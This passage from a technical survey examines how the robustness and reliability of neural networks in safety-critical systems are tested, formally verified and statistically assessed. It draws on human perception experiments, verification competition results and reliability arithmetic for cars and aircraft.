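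Testers also need a way to choose which changes to write rules for. Hu, Salay and colleagues used a checklist of hazards for computer vision and found 954 of its 1,470 entries relevant to single images. They compared these entries with the 50 image transformations in two software collections, and 45 of the transformations matched a hazard. They chose eight of these, including frost, defocus blur and compression.

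### How much frost can people see through?

The researchers' main contribution was to measure how far such a rule should extend. About 2,000 people saw each image for a fifth of a second and answered "car" or "not car". For each transformation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. They sorted the altered images by Δᵥ and looked for the point where people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. The table gives this limit for some transformations.

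| Transformation | ImageNet pictures | CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| Compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Low or high contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

Each limit becomes a requirement that a program can check. For frost on ImageNet pictures, a network's accuracy must not fall as long as Δᵥ is at most 0.84. A second requirement, with its own limits, is that the network must keep giving the same answers, right or wrong. Checking this can reveal faults that measuring accuracy alone would not. One network came second of seven for accuracy on compressed CIFAR-10 pictures but last for keeping its answers.

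The limits also show that Δᵥ is only a rough proxy for human recognition. If it tracked recognition perfectly, the limit would be the same for every transformation, but people tolerate twice as much blur as colour jitter on this scale. The experiment is therefore more useful than Δᵥ alone, because its limits correct for this difference.

None of the 13 networks that Hu, Salay and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this sounds worse than it is. To pass, a network's estimated loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less. Under random noise, ResNet-50 lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, which gave a sum of about 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, even a network with an estimated loss of zero would have failed. On ImageNet pictures, the networks' losses were all about half a point or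 less. The losses on CIFAR-10 are more worrying, as one network's accuracy fell by eight points under changes of contrast that people could tolerate.

The limits differ greatly between the two collections, and Hu, Salay and colleagues say that applying the method to a new task or kind of image requires new human data. People might also tolerate more damage if they could look for longer than a fifth of a second, which would make the limits too lenient for a car that has several seconds to react. The requirements concern average accuracy, so a network could meet them and still fail badly on a rare kind of vehicle.

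### Is the test image still a valid one?

All these rules alter an existing image. Some programs create images further from any original, so the tester needs to know whether the result shows anything at all. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They examined whether a generative model, a network that learns to produce images like its training data, can make this judgement.

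A variational autoencoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the image is invalid. Riccio and Tonella tested two validators that use this error. One sets its threshold using unrelated images, and the other sets it to reject very few training images.

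They applied both validators to images from five test generators. Of those in the table, DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, Sinvad alters the short list of numbers inside a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws the outline of a digit. Each generator started from images of one class, either 5s or pizzas, and searched for versions that the network no longer assigned to that class. For comparison, 220 people judged the images, with two people judging each image. The human figures leave out images on which the two disagreed.

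| Generator and images | Valid to the two validators | Valid to people | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35%, 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37%, 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad, handwritten digits | 97%, 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100%, 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0%, 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100%, 100% | 60% | 83% |

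Overall, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but they wrongly rejected some inputs and wrongly accepted others. They rejected DeepJanus's house numbers, which people could often read, because black-and-white outlines look nothing like street photographs. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including incoherent patchworks, because a model that has learned from such varied pictures can rebuild almost any texture. The ImageNet figures come from only 20 images per generator.

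The last column matters more to a tester. Sinvad's house numbers were nearly all valid, but people saw a 5 in only 9% of the valid ones. If a network labels one of the others "1", the test program reports an error because the expected label is 5, even when a person would also read a 1. Across the five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. A validator can therefore filter out meaningless images, but it doesn't supply the expected label for the rest.

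### Testing vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so testers usually damage the image and keep the question and its correct answer fixed. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families this way, with 49 kinds of change in 133 settings. How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how far accuracy fell. A mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, cut accuracy on one set of questions by about 8 percentage points on average, and some changes that resampled or stretched the image cut it by up to 34.

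Saxena and colleagues describe the models as strong on meaning but spatially fragile. A tester who started with the worst-looking images and stopped when the model answered correctly would therefore miss some of the largest faults. Testers can use a measure like Δᵥ to help decide which changes a model should withstand, but not to predict which ones it will. The fixed answer is also a proxy for human judgement, so a drop of 34 points is a fault only to the extent that people could still answer from the damaged picture.

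In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested models including CLIP on harder images that are not defined by a norm ball, such as objects with misleading words written on them and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong. They found that versions of CLIP made robust to adversarial attack can be more vulnerable to such images than the ordinary version. An engineer who chose a model for its score on norm-ball tests could therefore get one that makes more mistakes on real photographs.

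## What does a mathematical proof about a network establish?

A tester can run a network on thousands of altered images without finding an error, but the network may still mislabel an untested one. A proof rules out such errors for every input in a region, because it analyses the network's arithmetic instead of sampling its outputs.

### One claim about every input in a region

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write the usual claim as

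arg max_j f_j(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε,

where x is a given input, y is its correct label and ε is the radius of the norm ball. The largest radius at which the network keeps its label is the maximal safe radius. In the one-number traffic light, the network's two scores cross at 0.60, so the maximal safe radius at 0.40 is 0.20. For a real network the exact value is usually out of reach, but engineers can narrow it down. If they find an adversarial example at a distance of 0.25 and prove the claim for a radius of 0.15, the maximal safe radius lies between the two.

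A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. It can prove the claim, find a counterexample or stop without an answer. A verifier is sound if every claim it proves is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the claim or finds a counterexample.

### Solving the network exactly

Most verifiers are designed for networks whose hidden units compute a weighted sum s of their inputs and then apply the function ReLU(s) = max(0, s). A unit is active if it passes its sum on instead of outputting 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the region that produces this combination of active units violates the claim. Checking every combination would prove or refute the claim, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

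Reluplex, a solver from 2017, avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLU units. It searches for a counterexample while temporarily ignoring the ReLU rule, then repairs the units that break it. It splits a unit into those two cases only when the repairs keep failing.

Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One of the ten requirements is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

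Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the network met the requirement in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

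### Bounding the score

Many verifiers save time by calculating limits on the network's score instead of its exact range. Suppose a traffic-light network takes two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4.

A positive score means "go" and a negative score means "stop". At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 the score is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the label is "go". We want to prove that the label stays "go" if each measurement changes by at most 0.1, which puts x₁ in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5].

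Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₁ is in [0, 0.4].
2. x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so h₂ is in [0.3, 0.7].
3. The score is therefore in [−0.1, 0.7].

This proves nothing, because the range includes negative scores, but it doesn't reveal a counterexample either. For h₁ to be 0, x₂ must be 0.5, and for h₂ to be 0.3, x₂ must be 0.3. No input meets both conditions, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent when both depend on x₂.

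Linear bound propagation keeps track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on the inputs by carrying formulas instead of numbers. Both sums are at least 0 throughout the region, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Adding them cancels x₂, and the score becomes 2x₁ − 0.9. This is at least 0.1, so the label is "go" everywhere in the region.

The formula is no longer exact if a unit is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. If its sum s can range from l (below 0) to u (above 0), the verifier encloses the unit between two straight lines:

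αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For sums between −1 and 1, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 at s = 0, where the true output is 0. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove a true claim.

When the bounds are too loose to prove a claim, a verifier can branch, which means dividing the problem into smaller cases. If we cut the range of x₂ in half, interval arithmetic gives a lowest score of 0 in each half, which is not enough. If we cut it into quarters, the lowest score is 0.05 in every quarter, which proves the claim. This works with two measurements, but halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. For images, verifiers usually branch on hidden units instead, treating the active and inactive cases separately where the bounds are too loose.

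The tool α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it won that year's competition. It won again in 2026.

### Dividing by the greatest rate of change

A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how fast the score can change as the input moves. It gives a safe radius by division:

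safe radius = safety margin / greatest rate of change.

In the small network, changing each measurement by at most r changes the score by at most 2r, whichever units are active. The score at the centre is 0.3, so the label stays the same if each measurement changes by less than 0.3/2 = 0.15. In this case, 0.15 is also the maximal safe radius, because the score is 0 at x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.4.

The greatest rate of change is hard to calculate for a deep network, so engineers often multiply the limits of the individual layers. In the example, each hidden unit can change by at most 2r and the score by the sum of the two changes, which gives a limit of 4r and a safe radius of 0.075. This radius is valid, but it is half the true value. If the method overestimated the rate of change by a factor of two at every layer of a ten-layer network, the proved radius would be about a thousand times too small.

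But once engineers know the limit, finding a safe radius for a new input takes one division, which a car could do while driving. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe a search that uses the limit to reduce a continuous region to a finite grid. If every input in the region is within 0.01 of a grid point and the score changes by at most twice the distance between two inputs, a score above 0.02 at every grid point proves that the score is positive throughout the region.

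### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing doesn't require any analysis of the network's insides. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. A small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the shares of the labels can't change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the new classifier keeps its label within an L₂ distance of

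r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 784-pixel image, alters each pixel by about 0.023.

More noise gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognise the image. If doubling the noise to 1.0 reduces the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the radius falls to about 0.25. The probabilities are also estimates, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so a car that relied on it would have to run the network many times for every camera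 image.

### Why some proofs take so long

A set of test problems in the 2026 competition illustrates why no verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Its designer turned logic puzzles called 3-SAT formulas into networks. The task in each puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or c".

ReLU units can represent a 3-SAT formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 1 if all three are false. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 excludes the values in between. A verifier that could quickly prove or refute a property of any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT formula, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

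This concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the competition, which had up to 100 variables each.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. But nearly a third of the problems came from very small sentence classifiers. Ladner and colleagues also report results for six image networks whose designer had trained them to be provably robust. The designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

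| Images and change per pixel | Network | Correct on normal images | Proved correct within the radius | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
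| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved greatly reduces its accuracy. For pixel changes of up to 8/255, the better network is provably correct on 35.5% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the network of Bartoldson and colleagues withstood a strong attack on 73.7%. Some of that gap may reflect attacks that nobody has found, but the networks also differ. The provable network misclassified over 40% of normal images, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a car.

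At 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but it also has more images that the verifier did not settle. If all the unsettled images were safe, the wide network would score 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The unsettled images in the whole table took about 35 days of computing time.

A verifier's success depends on more than the network's size. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGGNet-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of these claims allow only a single pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 claims about vision transformers with two or three layers, at a radius of 1/255 and in up to 100 seconds each.

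Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. This result is doubtful because the problems' designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so the organisers could rarely have detected a false proof. ACT settled only 49 of 200 problems with another type of image network.

The results closest to driving are not encouraging. One set of 45 problems uses networks that classify German road signs, with three test images per network and five radii. No tool proved any of the claims, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. On a set of indoor scenes, four tools proved 93 of 100 claims, but the camera in those scenes moves only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree.

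### Proofs that go beyond sample points

All of these image proofs start from particular test images, and a car's camera will never record exactly those images again. Requiring any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to get the same label would not solve this, because a useful network has to change its label somewhere and so can't meet the requirement.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore apply the requirement only where the network is confident. For every pair of inputs x and x′,

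if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then x and x′ get the same label.

Here conf(x) is the probability that the network gives its top label, and κ is a chosen threshold. Joining two copies of the network into one larger network lets a verifier check a pair.

In the one-number traffic light, the gap between the two scores is ten times the distance from 0.60. With two classes, the usual formula for confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which exceeds 0.9 when the gap exceeds 2.2. The network is more than 90% confident only for inputs below 0.38 or above 0.82. Every such input is at least 0.22 from the boundary, so the requirement holds for κ = 0.9 and any ε up to 0.22. An engineer can prove this once and then rely on it for inputs that nobody has tested.

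But the guarantee depends on how the network's confidence is calculated. If the engineer halves both scores, every label stays the same, but only inputs below 0.16 reach 90% confidence. These inputs are at least 0.44 from the boundary, so the proved radius doubles although the boundary hasn't moved. A network whose confidence never reaches the threshold passes automatically. An engineer who reports κ and ε should therefore also report how many realistic inputs exceed the threshold.

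Athavale and colleagues tested networks with at most 50 units on tables of personal data. For a network that assesses credit risk, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. Two years later, in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) handled networks with up to 500 units. They tracked the difference between the two copies of the network directly, which gives tighter bounds than tracking each copy and subtracting.

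The largest of these networks recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. For ε = 0.001 and κ = 0.6, the proof covered the full range of every reading and took 1.4 seconds. A single ACAS Xu network was much harder to verify, even over a restricted range of inputs. At the same ε, the proof took 182 seconds for κ = 0.99 and nearly two hours for κ = 0.7, and the tool timed out at κ = 0.6.

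The 2026 study also proposes a weaker requirement, which forbids a change of label only if the network is confident about both inputs. For example, it could allow a small change to turn "dog" at 95% into "cat" at 60%, because a system that rejects answers below 80% would ignore the "cat". The weaker requirement is reasonable when a person has time to review the rejected cases, but less so in a car that hands control to an inattentive driver.

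### From the proof to the running program

A proof about a norm ball can show that a network's label stays the same throughout the ball, but the ball fits human judgement poorly and the label may be wrong. Global robustness solves neither problem. A network that confidently labels noise, like those Salvatore and colleagues tested, could give the same wrong answer to every neighbouring image.

The verifier may also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such failures, although its team built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

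Engineers would not have to trust the verifier if it wrote out a proof that a simpler program could check. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, Gokavarapu (2025) proposes a design in which each step comes with a short certificate that a checker can confirm using exact fractions. For example, if a counterexample would need both x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2, adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so no counterexample exists. Gokavarapu hasn't yet tested the design, but Ladner and colleagues make checkable proofs a long-term goal for the competition.

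Even a correct proof applies to an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. Computers round at each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the proved margin is tiny, the car's program might still calculate a score on the wrong side of zero.

When Ladner and colleagues checked counterexamples, they ran every one on a fixed version of the same software and treated output errors of up to 0.0001 as a separate category. They acknowledge that borderline cases may come out differently on another system. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, allow for rounding on ordinary processors, but the engineer still has to show that the deployed program performs the calculation the verifier analysed. For example, the proof no longer applies if the engineer later rounds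 the weights to fit a smaller chip.

### When the requirement can be written down

Nobody can write a formula that picks out all the images containing a pedestrian. An engineer working on a camera that has to recognise pedestrians therefore proves something about how the network behaves on a norm ball, which is the set of all images within a fixed distance of a given image.

Collision avoidance differs from image classification because its inputs are physical quantities. Engineers can define "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of angle, speed and distance, and prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" anywhere in those ranges. The proof doesn't depend on sample points or on how a person would label an image. Aviation experts still have to choose the right requirements, and ten requirements can't describe everything a pilot would want. But people can read and dispute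 a written requirement, which they can't do with a hypothetical human oracle.

Other control and maintenance tasks have written requirements. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, tools must determine whether a safety condition holds in every state that a controlled system can reach within fixed limits. The systems have two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to six. Another set, from the aerospace company Collins, involves networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of its requirements specify the range in which the estimate must fall for certain sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62 problems.

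Researchers have tried to extend this kind of proof to networks that take camera images as input. For a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, they attached a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. This let them state requirements in terms of position and heading. Nine tools settled all 60 problems of this type, proving the requirement in 59. However, the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they don't apply if a real runway has a puddle or shadow that never appears in those images. Someone has to judge whether the generated images are close enough to the real ones.

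## Can testing and operating experience show that errors are rare enough?

Nobody can prove that a deep network will recognise every pedestrian in camera images, but an engineer can try to show that its errors are rare enough to be acceptable. That requires a target error rate and evidence that the true rate is below it.

### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion on which a system has to respond, such as a new scene for a network to classify. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its operational profile. For a network N, it is the overall error G from earlier, with the human oracle H supplying the true label:

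Σₓ O(x) × 1{N(x) ≠ H(x)},

where O(x) is again the chance of meeting input x. Bensalem and colleagues equate this sum with the failure measure in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. If the oracle returns "cannot tell", the engineer has to decide separately which responses are safe.

Suppose a car meets three kinds of scene.

| Scene | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution |
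|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Rain | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000099 |
| Fog | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 0.000100 |

The probability of failure on demand is 0.000208, or about 1 in 4,800, and fog accounts for nearly half of it. If the owner moves to a coast where 5% of scenes are foggy, the probability rises to about 1 in 200, although the network hasn't changed.

### Three divided by the target

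If a system fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs this chance to be at most 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. With one failure, the number rises to about 47,000, and with two, to about 63,000.

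"95% confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that this system's failure rate is below p.

The demands also have to be independent and come from the operational profile. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in under 17 minutes, but pictures of one street on one afternoon amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent demands. If a system did face ten independent demands a second, a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands would mean an average of 3.6 failures an hour.

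### A third of a million years

For systems that run continuously, engineers set a target failure rate per hour. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the best-known target, which limits catastrophic failures in civil airliners to fewer than one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement excluded software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable. By the formula above, testing whether a system meets the target would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

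Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

They also considered whether engineers could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

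Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. But a flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to aircraft, and it wouldn't apply to a car's camera either.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. There are about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do that. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Crashes and injuries are much more common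 than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good answer to the arithmetic, but a fleet of that size would already be in public use, so the public would take the risk before the evidence was available.

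### How much prior evidence helps

Engineers can combine test results with any reasons they already have to trust a system, such as how they designed it or how similar systems have performed. In Bayesian inference, they express that trust as probabilities and update these as results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini use this method to show how little someone with no prior opinion can learn from a test. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). For example, after 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and only a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000.

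A strong prior opinion changes this, but it needs support. Bayesian methods normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody has. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. An assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million." Many sets of probabilities fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

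Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. In the worst case, after n demands without failure, the good systems fail at exactly ε and the bad ones at only just above p, because these are the hardest to tell apart. The confidence that the rate is at most p is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table shows how many failure-free demands bring this to 95% when p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in a million.

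| Prior confidence θ | Demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

An assessor who is already 90% confident needs a quarter of the usual testing. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, with ε again a hundred times lower, the same assessor would still need about 86,000 years of testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues accept that some targets will remain out of reach.

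A single failure also greatly increases the number of demands needed. With 90% prior confidence, the number rises from 7,500 to about 123,000 if the assessor accepts that the true rate could be as low as 1 in a billion. After a failure, the worst case is that the good systems are extremely good, because the failure then almost certainly came from a bad one. Before the failure, the cautious assumption was that good systems fail at 1 in a million. An assessor who kept that assumption afterwards would calculate only about 54,000 demands, which is too optimistic.

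Engineers normally fix a system after it fails. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result that it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, than to restart the count. Even this may overestimate a neural network's reliability, because retraining can cause errors on inputs that it used to get right.

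Conclusions drawn from operating experience also depend on how detailed the logs are. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record failures but not their type, such as whether a car braked needlessly or failed to brake when necessary. They found that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

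It is unclear what evidence would justify 90% confidence in a deep network. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it succeeds again is only 11/12. Zhao, Salako and colleagues place more hope in surrounding the network with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

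### Simulation and easier targets

Simulation can produce rare scenes far faster than road driving can. Fog makes up 0.1% of inputs in the earlier table, so if the network errs on fewer than 10% of foggy scenes, fog adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the total error rate. A tester can show that the network meets this 10% limit by running it on 29 independent foggy scenes with no errors. On ordinary roads, the car would have to pass through about 29,000 scenes to encounter 29 foggy ones.

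This saving depends on two further claims. The tester has to know how common fog is, because if its true share is 0.5%, fog's contribution is five times as large as assumed. Simulated fog must also affect the network as real fog does. A simulated mile can only reveal failures whose causes are in the simulation. This limits what can be concluded from the more than 10 billion miles that Waymo had simulated by 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, even though that total exceeds Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion.

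Another reply is that a network doesn't have to meet the target for the whole system. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues work backwards from an accident, such as an underwater robot getting too close to a pipeline, through the chain of faults that could cause it. They then give each component a share of the acceptable risk. If an accident requires both a network and its backup to fail, and each fails once in 10,000 demands, multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 100 million, and 30,000 tests of each seem to be enough.

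But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that they usually aren't, because some inputs are hard for every design. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each component fails on 1% of those and on nothing else. Each fails once in 10,000 demands, but both fail together once in a million, a hundred times more often than the multiplication gives.

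### Dividing the input space into cells

An ordinary accuracy test checks one point at a time. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that aims to get more from each labelled input by also testing the area around it. Dong and colleagues extended the method.

Their main example is a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the network has to give it one of two labels, which could stand for red and green lights. The method has four steps:

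1. Find the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, here 0.004013. Divide the square into cells slightly narrower than that, 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell. The researchers place a smooth bump over every data point and add the bumps together, so cells near many points get a high probability.
3. Give each cell a correct label, then run the network on random points in the cell and count how often it gives a different one.
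4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results.

If three cells have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and error rates of 0%, 1% and 5%, the estimated overall error rate is 0% + 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%. A plain average of the error rates would be 2%.

The method can also use the proofs from the previous section. If a verifier proves that the network is correct on 80% of a cell, an engineer can assume that it errs on the other 20%.

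| Data | Error on test set | Average over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Second artificial set | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Third artificial set | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens example, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because inputs are most common near the decision boundary, where the network makes most of its mistakes. On the digits, weighting lowers the estimate. The image networks do worse by this method than on their test sets because they make errors close to images that they get right.

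The first two rows are harder to accept. The method assumes that the data come from the operational profile. If they do, the error on a test set drawn from the same data is already a fair estimate of the probability of failure, yet this error is nearly four times the weighted estimate in the first row and almost ten times in the second. Zhao, Huang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the networks are robust, but the labels in step 3 may explain it better. A cell that contains data points takes its label from them. In an empty cell, the network labels random points and its majority answer is treated as correct, so a network that gets the entire cell wrong is recorded as making no errors there.

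The stated margin of error also looks too small. For the Siemens example, both papers give 0.4899% as the upper limit with 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the published limit is consistent only with adding 1.96 times the variance itself. With the square root, the limit is about 0.88%.

### What the cells assume about labels

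All inputs within a cell are supposed to have the same correct label. This assumption is based on an observation that, in common image datasets, images with different labels are far apart compared with the size of the norm balls used in robustness research. But that observation covers only the images in the dataset, and people might give other labels to the images that lie between them.

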